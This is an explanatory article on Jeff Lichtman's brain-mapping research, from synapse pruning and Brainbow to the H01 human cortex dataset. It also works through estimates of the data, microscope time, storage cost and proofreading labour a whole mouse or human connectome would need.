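# Jeff Lichtman on the scale of brain mapping and what it means for brain emulation

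## Who is Jeff Lichtman, and why did he turn to mapping every connection?

Jeff Lichtman (born 1951) is an American neuroscientist at Harvard University who maps the connections between nerve cells. He graduated from Bowdoin College in 1973 and earned an MD and PhD at Washington University in St. Louis in 1980. After postdoctoral work at Harvard Medical School, he set up his own laboratory at Washington University, then moved to Harvard as a professor in 2004. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced in *New Divisional Dean of Science* (2024) that he would become dean of science on 1 July 2024. He kept his laboratory, and Hellmiss (2026) profiled one of its postdoctoral fellows in *MCB Spotlight* in November 2026. His long-term aim is a wiring diagram showing every connection in a whole mammalian brain.

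A brain contains nerve cells, or neurons, which carry signals, and supporting cells called glia. A neuron takes in signals through its dendrites, which are short, bushy branches around the cell body. If the input is strong enough, the neuron sends an electrical pulse down its axon, a much longer branch that may run to the far side of the brain or down the spinal cord. Neurons pass signals to one another at sites called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In a December 2024 podcast interview, *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, Lichtman told the physicist Sean Carroll that each neuron receives input from something like 10,000 others and sends output to about 10,000 more. A connectome is the complete map of these connections in a whole nervous system or a stated part of one, and connectomics is the making and study of such maps.

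For a century anatomists saw only a small part of this. In the 1880s the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal took up a stain invented by an Italian, Camillo Golgi, which fully colours about 1% of the neurons in a piece of tissue, at random. Because the other 99% stayed invisible, Cajal could follow one cell from its dendrites to its axon, and he worked out that signals travel in that direction. But nobody could count how many axons meet on one cell, or how many cells one axon reaches. Lichtman told Carroll that his generation grew up on stick-figure diagrams drawn from stains like this, and that many people took them for the brain itself. Staining every cell doesn't help if they all come out the same brown, because nobody can tell one wire from the next.

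### Surplus wiring at birth

Lichtman's interest in those missing counts goes back to his doctoral work on how rats salivate. In *Connectomics at the Nano and Petascale*, a 2019 lecture (Lichtman, 2021), he recalled that his parents laughed at the subject. His supervisor, Dale Purves, had pointed him to the submandibular ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the salivary glands. These neurons have no dendrites, so axons from the brainstem form synapses directly on the cell bodies, in a thin sheet of tissue that is easy to reach.

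He put an electrode into one cell and gradually increased the shock to the incoming nerve. A stronger shock fires more axons, and each extra axon that contacts the cell adds a step to its response. In adult rats, most cells responded in one large step because a single axon supplied them, and it was strong enough to fire the cell by itself. About a fifth had a second input, which was always too weak to do so. In one-day-old pups, the response rose in several small steps, five in the cell he showed. So as a rat matures, each cell loses incoming axons but gains synapses, going from many axons with perhaps one synapse each to one axon with dozens.

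He then recorded from cells two at a time to work out which of them shared an axon. Two cells shared an axon if no shock would fire one without the other. The cells belonging to one axon were scattered among cells belonging to others, in a different pattern in every ganglion he mapped.

The same thing happens where nerves meet muscle, and there his laboratory could watch it. By Lichtman's figures, one motor axon reaches 80 to 85% of the fibres in a muscle at birth, but only about 5% in the adult. Electron microscope images of one nerve-muscle synapse in a newborn mouse showed 11 axons. That count is consistent with his figures, since in a muscle served by 14 axons, each reaching 80 to 85% of the fibres, every fibre would have 11 or 12. A week after birth, typically two are left. A graduate student in the laboratory photographed one such synapse in a living mouse every day from day 11 of its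 life. One axon spread while the other shrank back, and by day 14 only one remained, as it would for the rest of the animal's life.

Neuroscientists call this synapse elimination, or pruning. Lichtman told The Harvard Crimson in 2011 that his doctoral work made him want to find the rules that determine which connections stay, and that he came to see pruning as one way the outside world changes the nervous system. His theory is that learning works the same way. A child starts with far more wiring than it needs, experience removes most of it, and the remaining wiring is the adult's knowledge. That would explain why memories last for decades without upkeep and why adults are so hard to retrain.

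The evidence for pruning is very good in muscle and in the ganglion, and Lichtman points to work by another researcher, Sugihara, that shows the same narrowing in the cerebellum, which is part of the brain proper. The link between pruning and memory is a conjecture, and he presents it as one. In the lecture he called it his *idée fixe* and said, "I'm not a reliable narrator here." He also accepts that experience can change the strength of a synapse without changing the wiring, and most research on learning is about these changes in strength.

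Either way, to test the conjecture and find out what experience does to a circuit, researchers have to see all the competing axons at once, which a sparse stain doesn't allow. Lichtman also has a medical reason for wanting this. He told Szalinski (2014), in *Pruning Landscapes*, that he suspects schizophrenia, autism and some other conditions may be faults of wiring, which he calls "connectopathies", and that nobody can check this without a wiring diagram.

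### Six maps of one small muscle

The first complete mammalian wiring diagrams from his laboratory were of a muscle that moves a mouse's ear. Lu, Tapia and colleagues (2009), in *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, chose it because it is thin and few neurons supply it. Unlike any piece of brain, it has no wiring that leads elsewhere, so a map of it can be complete. They used mice in which every motor axon glows yellow, imaged the muscles with a light microscope, and traced every branch with software that a person had to supervise.

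They mapped six muscles from four mice. Each muscle had about 200 fibres and 14 or 15 axons. The smallest axons served one fibre and the largest served 37. The software could trace at most 4 millimetres of axon an hour, and corrections by hand cut that to about half a millimetre. At that rate, tracing the roughly 105 millimetres of axon in an average muscle would take about 210 hours, for a connectome of 15 cells.

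No two maps matched. In one mouse the left muscle had 15 axons and the right had 14, and the largest axon connected to 37 fibres on the left and 28 on the right. To compare branching patterns, Lu and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one axon's tree into its counterpart's. Left-right pairs from the same animal differed by 9.0 edits on average, and pairs of random computer-generated trees differed by 8.9, so how an axon branches on the left can't be used to predict how its partner branches on the right. All six muscles did have many small axons and a few large ones, in the same proportions. Much of the wiring was also wasteful, with axons that doubled back on themselves or split much earlier than necessary.

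Lu and colleagues attributed the variety to pruning. A lost connection never comes back, so if a different axon loses at one fibre early on, later contests at other fibres may also go differently. This is a reasonable inference, but they had mapped only adult muscles and so hadn't observed the pruning itself.

I think the result fits poorly with any version of the memory theory that attributes all individual differences to experience.

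The two sides of one mouse have the same genes and presumably much the same experiences, yet their wiring differed. So chance alone can make wiring individual, and a difference between two brains doesn't necessarily reflect something learned. Lichtman acknowledged to Carroll that development leaves some of the wiring to chance, or to things that don't matter for survival.

The 2009 paper also drew a sharp contrast with simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons looked nearly identical from one worm to the next. Later work on genetically identical worms, in which Lichtman took part, has weakened that contrast. He told Carroll that about 40% of the connections between pairs of cells were unique to each animal. The variable connections were mostly weak, often a single synapse, and the strong ones appeared in every worm.

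### Brainbow

Yellow axons were manageable in a muscle with only 15 of them, but for denser tissue Lichtman wanted every cell in its own colour. Jean Livet, a postdoctoral fellow who joined the laboratory in 2002, told Frankel (2008), in *In Living Color*, that Lichtman kept repeating, "More colors would be helpful." Livet, Lichtman and the neurobiologist Joshua Sanes devised a way to assign the colours at random. Livet, Weissman and colleagues (2007) published the method under the name Brainbow in *Transgenic strategies for combinatorial expression of fluorescent proteins in the nervous system*.

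It starts with a cassette, a stretch of DNA that the researchers add to the mouse genome. In the simplest version, the cassette has a promoter followed by genes for a red, a yellow and a cyan fluorescent protein, in that order. The promoter switches on the gene directly after it, so by default the cell makes only the red protein.

Short sequences called lox sites lie between the genes. An enzyme called Cre recognises them, cuts out the DNA between two matching sites and joins the loose ends. Livet's idea was to alternate two kinds of lox site that do not match each other. One possible cut removes the red gene and moves the yellow gene next to the promoter. The other removes both the red and yellow genes and leaves the cyan gene there. Either cut also removes one site of the other pair, so a second cut is impossible and the colour is permanent. Cre makes one cut or the other at random. In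 cultured cells the two were about equally common, with averages of 50 yellow cells and 52 cyan cells per microscope field.

A single cassette yields only three colours, but genes injected into a mouse egg usually end up in the genome as several copies in a row, and Cre acts on each copy separately. Lichtman told Frankel that this works like a slot machine, where each copy is a reel and the cell's colour is the blend of the results. A three-colour cassette present in *n* copies allows (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 blends, so three copies allow ten, and the eight copies in the mouse line that Livet and colleagues studied most closely allow 45. When they bred mice with the extra copies removed, each neuron showed one pure colour.

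To count the usable hues, Livet and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell randomly chosen pairs of labelled axon terminals apart by colour. The observer could distinguish 98.9% of pairs. About one pair in 89 was indistinguishable, as expected from a palette of 89 equally common colours. A computer analysis of cell bodies in another mouse line estimated 166 colours. The number of copies could account for only 45 colours, about half of the 89, and the team suggested that recombination between neighbouring copies might add more.

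The method did work in one part of the brain. In a small block of cerebellum, they traced 341 axons and 93 of the cells that receive their signals, and showed that a typical receiving cell takes input from several different axons. Neuroscientists had long assumed this without seeing it directly. The tracing was easier, though, because only some of the neurons in that block of mouse brain were coloured.

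### Too fine for light

When every neuron is labelled, the microscope's resolution becomes the problem. A lens cannot separate two points that are closer than about λ/2NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The muscle study used a very good lens, with a numerical aperture of 1.4, and light of 530 nanometres or a little more, which gives a limit of about 200 nanometres. The limit in depth is worse, at about 600 nanometres, judging by the spacing of the images in that study.

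The thinnest axons in the cortex are around 0.1 micrometres wide and lie pressed against one another. A spot of blur 0.2 micrometres across and 0.6 deep can hold about a dozen of them. Colour doesn't help tell them apart at that scale, because a red axon and a cyan axon inside the same spot blend into a third colour.

Repeated colours make it worse. Lichtman's group later counted 1,400 axons in a piece of mouse cortex equivalent to a cube about 12 micrometres on a side. With 89 hues, about 16 axons would share each one. Other groups have since added colours, according to the review *Historical trends in neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques*, but extra colours don't reduce the blur. Helmstaedter (2008) had already noted that light microscopy can follow sparsely labelled branches over long distances but fails where the labelling is dense.

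Seventeen years after Brainbow was invented, Lichtman told Carroll that it was "fantastic" in the peripheral nerves, where he had used it to study motor axons, but that the brain's wires are too tightly packed to see with an ordinary fluorescence microscope. He joked that it had been "tremendously useful as screensavers". For the brain, his group switched to electron microscopes, which can resolve the membrane around every wire, and imaged the tissue in slices about 30 nanometres thick.

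## How does his group turn tissue into a wiring diagram, and what has it found?

Lichtman's group cuts brain tissue into thousands of very thin slices, images each one with an electron microscope, and uses software to follow every cell from slice to slice. The cutting and imaging are called serial-section electron microscopy. Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues used this method to map a speck of mouse cortex in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex* (2015). The group then worked with Google to scale it up to about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset, known as H01.

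### Cutting and imaging

Researchers first fix the tissue, using chemicals to lock its proteins in place before it decays. For a mouse, they pump the fixative through the anaesthetised animal's heart. They can't do that with a person, so for H01 they put the fresh surgical sample straight into fixative. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that its neurons and glia were as well preserved as in rodents.

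Next they soak the tissue in osmium and other heavy metals, which collect in the membranes around cells. Heavy atoms scatter more electrons, so the membranes stand out under the microscope. The researchers then embed the tissue in resin, which sets into a block hard enough to cut.

A diamond knife shaves slices off the block. They float on water in a small trough behind the blade until a moving plastic tape picks them up. For the mouse study, the machine collected about 1,000 slices a day without anyone handling them. Those slices were 29 nanometres thick, and the 5,019 slices of H01 averaged 33.9 nanometres. At either thickness, an axon 100 nanometres wide running parallel to the cut spans about three slices.

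In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) compare the tape to a film strip. The researchers cut it into strips and stick them to silicon wafers, which gives them a library of slices they can image again later. Other groups image the top of the block, shave it off, and image the new surface, so they have only one chance to image each layer.

The pixels were 3 nanometres wide in the mouse study and 4 in H01. A stained membrane is 6 to 8 nanometres wide, so it covers about two pixels, which is enough to tell two touching axons apart.

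Imaging speed was a bigger problem than sharpness. The microscope in the 2015 study scanned about a million pixels a second. H01 has about 1.4 million billion pixels, so scanning alone would have taken that microscope about 44 years. For H01, the group used a 61-beam microscope that images a hexagon of about 10,000 square micrometres at once. One slice could produce 350 gigabytes of overlapping image tiles.

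Software stitches the tiles into whole slices and then lines up the slices. Each slice has shifted and stretched a little differently, so the software compares small patches of neighbouring slices, measures how far each patch has moved, and warps the images until they match.

### Tracing the cells

The result is a grey image made of voxels, which are three-dimensional pixels. Segmentation means deciding which voxels belong to the same cell. Kasthuri and colleagues reported that an experienced person needs about 15 minutes to do this for one cubic micrometre. At that rate, one person working without a break would need about 30,000 years to segment H01.

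H01 relied instead on flood-filling networks, which Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Flood-Filling Networks*. Earlier programs marked the likely boundaries in an image, then grouped the voxels between them in a separate step. A flood-filling network does both together, one cell at a time.

The program starts from a single voxel, usually one far from any visible boundary. The network takes in a small block of the image around that voxel, 33 by 33 by 17 voxels in the original version, along with a record of which voxels it has already assigned to the cell. For every voxel in the block, it outputs a probability that the voxel belongs to the same cell. The program then checks a short distance away in each direction. Wherever the probability is at least 0.9, it moves the block there and runs the network again. The filled region spreads along the axon or dendrite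 until there are no new places to move the block, and then the program starts on another cell.

Januszewski and colleagues also biased the filling toward stopping too early rather than leaking into the neighboring cell. Once the network has given a voxel a probability below 0.5, later passes can lower that number but can't raise it.

In H01 this produced many fragments, which the software then had to join. For two neighbouring fragments, it ran the network once from a point in each. If the two runs filled consistent regions, it treated the fragments as one object.

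A second network finds the synapses by labelling voxels on the sending and receiving sides. A third classifies each synapse as excitatory, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, or inhibitory, which makes it less likely. People who checked a selection of axons in H01 found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. About 3% of the synapses it reported weren't real. The missed inhibitory synapses matter for anyone modelling a circuit, because inhibition limits the circuit's activity.

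### Split errors, merge errors and proofreading

Segmentation goes wrong in two ways. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons.

A merge error usually does more damage than a split. The H01 team carefully traced two axons and found that one connected to 397 cells and the other to 251. Had the software joined these axons at a single point, the map would have shown one neuron with up to 648 partners, with no way to tell which partners belonged to which axon. Any pathway traced through that neuron might link cells that aren't actually connected. A split only removes connections from a neuron's list. Merges also take much more work to fix by hand, as Januszewski and colleagues pointed out.

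Reducing merge errors increases split errors, and vice versa. Shapson-Coe and colleagues made two versions of H01 and corrected the same 104 neurons in both. The version that joined fragments more freely needed an average of 400 merge corrections and 238 split corrections per neuron, while the stricter version needed 257 merge corrections and 504 split corrections. The team used the stricter version for all its later analyses even though it needed more corrections in total, which makes sense if merge errors are worse.

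Software can catch some merges by itself. In H01, a program labelled points along each object as axon, dendrite or another part of a cell. If an object looked like an axon on one side of a junction and a dendrite on the other, the program cut it at the point that made the labels within each piece most consistent.

People have to find the remaining errors. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes proofreaders viewing the images and coloured segments together, rotating them in three dimensions, and joining or cutting the segments by hand. At the stricter version's rate of 761 corrections per neuron, the roughly 16,000 neurons in H01 would need about 12 million corrections. By comparison, FlyWire, a map of a fruit fly's brain, took about three million edits, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

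Segmentation has improved a lot since H01. Google's current system, PATHFINDER, considers several ways of assembling fragments and scores how plausible each resulting shape is as a neuron. It makes about a tenth as many errors on mouse axons as the best earlier methods. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding computer-generated neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data cut errors by a further 4.4%, mostly by reducing merges. Januszewski and Rieger still call human checking the slowest step.

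Researchers are now automating the checking too. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a tool that reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4%. Li and colleagues tested whether AI models that handle both images and text could make a proofreader's decisions, using a score where guessing gets 50%. Claude Opus 5, given no examples, scored 73% on split errors in mouse tissue and 57% on merge errors in fly tissue. Smaller open models did much better after training on proofreaders' past decisions, and the best reached 95% on splits and 91% on merges.

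The models did worse on human tissue when they had been trained only on mice and flies. The best score of any model there was 85% for catching splits and 77% for catching merges, which are the more damaging error.

Researchers have finished a wiring diagram for a much smaller brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a proofread map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It is the largest finished map by number of neurons, and experts spent years checking it.

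Some groups hope to avoid many of these errors by returning to light microscopes. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, expand the tissue until a light microscope can distinguish the wires. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, give neurons protein barcodes, much as Brainbow gave them colours, so that software can match fragments by label as well as by shape. Jain and Lichtman find expansion especially promising because it makes different cell types easy to label.

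### Does closeness predict a connection?

The 2015 study examined whether maps this detailed are necessary. If axons connect to whatever dendrites they pass, researchers could work out the wiring from the rough paths of the cells, which a light microscope can show. This idea is called Peters' rule, after the anatomist Alan Peters, who disputes it. Some large simulations of the cortex depended on it.

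Kasthuri and colleagues reconstructed everything in 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, mostly by hand. The volume contained pieces of 193 dendrites and about 1,400 axons, with 1,700 synapses. Two people independently traced the finest branches in part of it and agreed on 565 of 568 spines (the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit) and 598 of 601 axon endings. At this resolution, a careful person can follow the wiring with very little ambiguity.

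About nine excitatory axons touched each spine, but almost always only one formed a synapse with it. A random guess at which one would be wrong about eight times in nine.

That leaves a weaker form of the rule, in which synapses form at random wherever an axon touches a spine. To test it, Kasthuri and colleagues counted redundant synapses. An axon that makes *n* synapses on the same dendrite makes *n* − 1 redundant ones. The part of the tissue they tested had 7,505 touches, 1,037 synapses and 78 redundant synapses. They then used a computer to reshuffle the synapses among the touches 80,000 times, keeping the number on each axon and each spine the same. The median number of redundant synapses was 52, and no shuffle reached 78.

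They also followed axons out of the small volume. Inside the volume, 63 axons had formed synapses on a particular dendrite, and another 63 had touched it equally often without connecting. Outside the volume, the first group made 11 more synapses on that dendrite and the second group made one.

Both tests show that axons prefer some dendrites to others, so closeness can't be the whole explanation. But the excess in the shuffling test is only 26 synapses out of 1,037, and chance accounts for two-thirds of the redundant ones. A statistical model of cortex based on closeness might therefore be roughly right about how often axons double up, even though it would get most individual connections wrong.

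The data also came from one mouse. The neuroanatomist Javier DeFelipe argued in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* that this made them unsuitable for statistics, and that the tracing was too slow to be a practical basis for modelling circuits. Kasthuri and colleagues asked whether the results justified the effort, and answered that "there is no reason to stop doing it until the results are boring."

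### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

H01 came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had to remove a piece of her left temporal cortex to reach the source of her seizures in the hippocampus, deeper in the brain. The sample is a slab about 3 millimetres long, 2 wide and 0.17 thick that runs through all six layers of the cortex. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced H01's first public release, three years before the paper appeared in *Science*.

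The aligned images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 terabytes. They show about 57,000 cells, including about 16,000 neurons and 32,000 glia. Most of the rest belong to blood vessels. The software found about 150 million synapses. The density of neurons was about a third lower than earlier estimates for this part of the human brain, and a little over a tenth of the density in comparable mouse cortex.

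The most interesting finding is that a few connections are much stronger than the rest. When an axon connected to a cell in H01, it made just one synapse 96.5% of the time, two 3% of the time, and four or more less than 0.1% of the time. But 39% of the 2,743 neurons with the most complete input received seven or more synapses from at least one axon. One of the two carefully traced axons made 53 synapses on a single neighbouring cell, but only one to four on almost all its other partners.

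Shapson-Coe and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this. In their simulation, each axon made its real number of synapses but could place them on any dendrite within reach. The real tissue had far more strong pairs than the simulation (P < 10⁻¹⁰). Most of the weak contacts looked incidental, formed where a fairly straight axon happened to cross a dendrite. H01 therefore suggests that Peters' rule may describe most connections reasonably well but fail for the few strongest, which may matter most to what a cell does.

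The simulation ran on the uncorrected map. Split errors would hide strong connections by dividing an axon's synapses among several fragments, so the true number of strong connections may be higher. Merge errors could instead make weak connections from two axons look like one strong connection. The two hand-checked axons are important because both still had strong connections after correction, including a connection of 30 synapses in the second axon.

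Kasthuri and colleagues had suggested that repeated synapses might result from pruning, with the surviving axons taking over sites that others had lost, as they do in muscle. An adult sample can't show whether that happened. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* compared young and adult mice and found little evidence of a net loss of synapses after birth. This is at most indirect evidence against Lichtman's theory, because a cell can lose axons and still gain synapses overall, as cells did in the salivary ganglion he studied as a student. A direct test would have to count the separate axons reaching each cortical cell at different ages.

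The team also found a few axons that coil into elaborate whorls or, as Jain and Lichtman put it, "tie themselves into knots". Nobody knows what the whorls are. They may be a rare feature of healthy brains, or a result of epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it. A pathologist had found the tissue normal under a light microscope, but that examination couldn't rule out changes at this scale. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* notes that the tissue was damaged, with collapsed blood vessels and swelling in the glial branches that wrap around them.

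At publication, the team reported correcting only 104 neurons, fewer than 1% of those in the sample, and said no single laboratory could proofread the rest by hand. It put the data and correction tools online so that other researchers could help.

H01 would be an incomplete circuit even with perfect proofreading, because the slab is so thin that many branches run out of it and the cell bodies at the other end are missing. Only about one neuron in six had at least 3,000 synapses on its dendrites in the reconstruction, although Lichtman puts the usual number of inputs at around 10,000.

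A single sample also can't show how much people differ. Shapson-Coe and colleagues expected the wiring of this part of the cortex to depend partly on experience. But they had no comparable map from a second person, so they couldn't tell whether a feature was typical of human cortex or particular to this patient.

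## How much data and time would a whole brain take?

In December 2024, Lichtman told Carroll that the images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain about a zettabyte, a thousand times more. A whole-brain map would have none of the cut branches that leave H01 incomplete. But making one requires taking the images, storing them, and correcting the map that software makes from them. Storage is the easiest of these tasks, and correction is by far the most expensive.

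### The 2014 estimate

Lichtman had worked through the problem ten years earlier with two computer scientists, Hanspeter Pfister and Nir Shavit. In 2014 their electron microscope recorded about a terabyte a day, enough for 16 images that each covered a square millimetre. A cubic millimetre of brain, cut into slices 30 nanometres thick, needs 33,333 of those images, so imaging it would have taken about six years. A mouse's cortex, at 112 cubic millimetres, would have taken more than 600 years.

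They had just received the first multi-beam microscope and expected it to record about 2.5 terabytes an hour. That would cut the time needed to image a cubic millimetre to 800 hours, and a mouse cortex to about ten years, or one year with ten microscopes. They estimated that a rat's cortex would produce about an exabyte of data and a human cortex, roughly 1,000 times larger, a zettabyte. They concluded that imaging a whole human cortex would require even faster microscopes, and suggested mapping smaller parts in the hope of finding rules that apply to the rest.

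Imaging was slower than they expected. At the expected 2.5 terabytes an hour, the 1,400 terabytes of H01 would have taken 23 days. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) reports that the imaging took 326 days. Breakdowns may explain part of the gap, since Lichtman told Carroll that the equipment still fails often and needs a lot of manual attention.

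### Working out the size

The size of the images depends on three numbers:

bytes = (tissue volume ÷ voxel volume) × bytes per voxel

H01's voxels measured 4 by 4 by 33.9 nanometres, which is 542 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre is 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so it holds about 1.84 × 10¹⁵ voxels. At one byte per voxel, enough for 256 shades of grey, that makes 1.84 petabytes. (H01 came to only 1.4 petabytes, so its images cover about three-quarters of a full cubic millimetre.)

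Collins and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million. At H01's resolution, a mouse brain would require 0.92 exabytes of data and a human brain 2.2 zettabytes. Lichtman's round numbers are therefore about right for the mouse and too low by a factor of two for the human, which hardly matters at this scale.

The size of the voxel matters more:

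| Voxel size (nanometres) | One cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 33.9 (H01) | 1.84 petabytes | 0.92 exabytes | 2.2 zettabytes |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 1.95 petabytes | 0.98 exabytes | 2.3 zettabytes |
| 8 × 8 × 33.9 | 0.46 petabytes | 0.23 exabytes | 0.55 zettabytes |
| 18 × 18 × 18 | 0.17 petabytes | 0.086 exabytes | 0.21 zettabytes |

Switching to 8-nanometre cubes would not reduce the data, because a cube that size has almost the same volume as one of H01's tall, narrow voxels. Keeping H01's slice thickness and doubling each pixel's width and height would cut the data to a quarter. With 18-nanometre cubes, a mouse brain would take about 86 petabytes and a human brain about 206 exabytes, an eleventh of the totals at H01's resolution.

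Collins and colleagues treat 18 nanometres as roughly the coarsest resolution at which researchers can still trace the wiring, and point out that several groups have done so with voxels of similar size. This limit assumes excellent staining and little damage. At 18 nanometres, a stained membrane is thinner than a voxel, so touching axons would be harder to tell apart. Coarser images could easily require more corrections later, and making those corrections costs much more than storing the data.

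Other published figures differ for less interesting reasons. An early 2020 article in Nautilus, based partly on an interview with Lichtman, gave two exabytes for a mouse brain. The number is the writer's own, and the article gives no voxel size, but storing two bytes per voxel would be enough to produce it. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (Marini, 2024) gave a much lower figure for a mouse connectome, 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes, or about a fortieth of an exabyte. This looks like a mix-up with the part of the mouse brain that Google was helping to map. That part is 2 to 3% of the brain (10 to 15 cubic millimetres) and would need 18,000 to 28,000 terabytes at H01's resolution.

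Lichtman told Carroll that a zettabyte is about as much digital content as the world produces in a year. He had made nearly the same comparison in 2014. The world produces far more data now than it did then, so the comparison makes the task sound harder than it is.

### Images and connections

These figures are all for images, and the list of connections is far smaller. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) started with 26 trillion one-byte voxels from about half of a fruit fly's central brain. Their final graph of about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections took up 26 megabytes, about a millionth as much.

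The same holds for mammals. In 2014 Lichtman, Pfister and Shavit allowed 64 bytes for each of the 20 million neurons and 200 billion synapses in a small mammal's cortex, which comes to about 13 terabytes. They wrote 8 terabytes, which seems to be a slip. Either amount would fit in the working memory of a large server.

*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage needed to list every synapse in a human brain. Each synapse takes 14 bytes, with a 5-byte number for each of the two neurons and a 2-byte number for each of the two contact points. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the list takes 6 petabytes, or about 20 if it includes the position and size of every contact. Nowinski counted a neuron's inputs and outputs together in the 10,000. Lichtman's figures are about 10,000 of each, which would double both totals. Even doubled, the list without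 positions and sizes would be more than 100,000 times smaller than the images.

In 2014, Lichtman and his co-authors argued for keeping the images even after the list exists. Researchers don't agree on which details matter, and anything left out of the list would be lost without the images.

### Storage

In 2014 an exabyte was more than any storage system could handle. Lichtman and two coauthors estimated that the data from a mouse brain would fill a dozen rooms with disks. They wanted computers beside the microscope to trace the cells as fast as the images arrived. Sending the data elsewhere wasn't practical. At 300 megabits a second, two petabytes would take about 1.75 years to arrive, and at that rate an exabyte would take more than 800 years.

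Disks have become cheap enough to change this for the mouse. Collins and colleagues used a 2023 price of $11 a terabyte, at which a mouse brain in 18-nanometre voxels costs about $940,000 to store and a human brain $2.3 billion. At H01's resolution, the same price per terabyte gives about $10 million for the mouse and $24 billion for the human. These figures cover one uncompressed copy and exclude other costs, such as electricity and replacement disks. Collins and colleagues also describe a compression method that shrank electron microscope images by up to 128 times without much harm to the segmentation. If it worked that well on a whole human brain at H01's resolution, the disks would cost about $190 million.

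### Imaging time

Imaging is a bigger obstacle, though buying more microscopes can shorten the work because they can run in parallel. Collins and colleagues compared three imaging systems. The one used for H01 scans the surface of each slice with electrons, while the other two send electrons through the slice to a camera.

| Microscope | Price each | Mouse brain, one microscope | Mouse brain, $100 million of microscopes | Human brain, $100 million of microscopes |
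|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older transmission microscope | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| 61-beam microscope used for H01 | $4 million | 438 years | 17.5 years | 42,061 years |
| Newer transmission microscope (projected) | $500,000 | 140 years | 0.69 years | 1,667 years |

The newer microscope deflects its beam to cover nine neighbouring tiles before the stage has to move. The estimate that imaging a mouse brain this way would take 0.69 years seems to assume that the microscopes never stop. The engineers who built the microscope expected four of them, running 65% of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, 200 of them would need about a year to image a mouse brain.

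A human brain would take the same 200 microscopes about 2,400 years. Finishing in ten years would require nearly 49,000 microscopes, which would cost about $24 billion, not counting buildings, staff or slicing. That is an absurd amount for a neuroscience project, but the obstacle is money, and microscopes keep getting faster. Viren Jain, who works on connectomics at Google, told Marini in 2024 that mapping a human brain might take "billions of dollars and hundreds of years" with existing technology.

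Slicing could delay the imaging. Collins and colleagues estimate that one machine of a current type would need 8.56 years to slice a mouse brain. The Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021) reported that the diamond knives were 4 millimetres long and a mouse brain about 10 millimetres thick, so researchers would have to divide the brain first and lose some tissue at every cut. At H01's slice thickness, 10 millimetres of brain would make about 295,000 slices. Lichtman told Carroll that his laboratory changes knives after about 3,000 slices, so one mouse brain would need about a hundred changes.

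A few bad slices in a row can ruin a tracing, because an axon may have different neighbours on the other side of the gap. Winfried Denk, a physicist who develops these methods, told the Simons Foundation that the process "has to work 9,000 out of 9,000 times".

### Labour

The male fruit fly map, the largest finished so far, shows how much work remains after the imaging. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, counted 166,691 neurons, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It was the first map to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs.

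The labour per neuron has fallen quickly. Scheffer and colleagues (2020) needed more than 50 person-years to proofread about 25,000 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about four hours per neuron, compared with about half an hour for the male fly.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 420 times as many as the fly. At half an hour per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 18,500 person-years, and a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would take about 23 million.

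A mouse neuron may well take more than half an hour to check because it can have much longer branches. A single large neuron in a mouse's cortex spreads about as far as an entire fly brain. But Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told the Simons Foundation that mouse wiring is easier to follow. He compared it to a bundle of electrical cables and the fly's to the strands of a cotton ball.

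The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. For 70 million neurons, that is about $3 or $4 per neuron for imaging and $100 to $300 for proofreading. If proofreading took 18,500 person-years, even the lower estimate would come to about $380,000 per person-year. The Wellcome Trust must therefore have assumed that a mouse neuron takes far more work to proofread than a male fly neuron.

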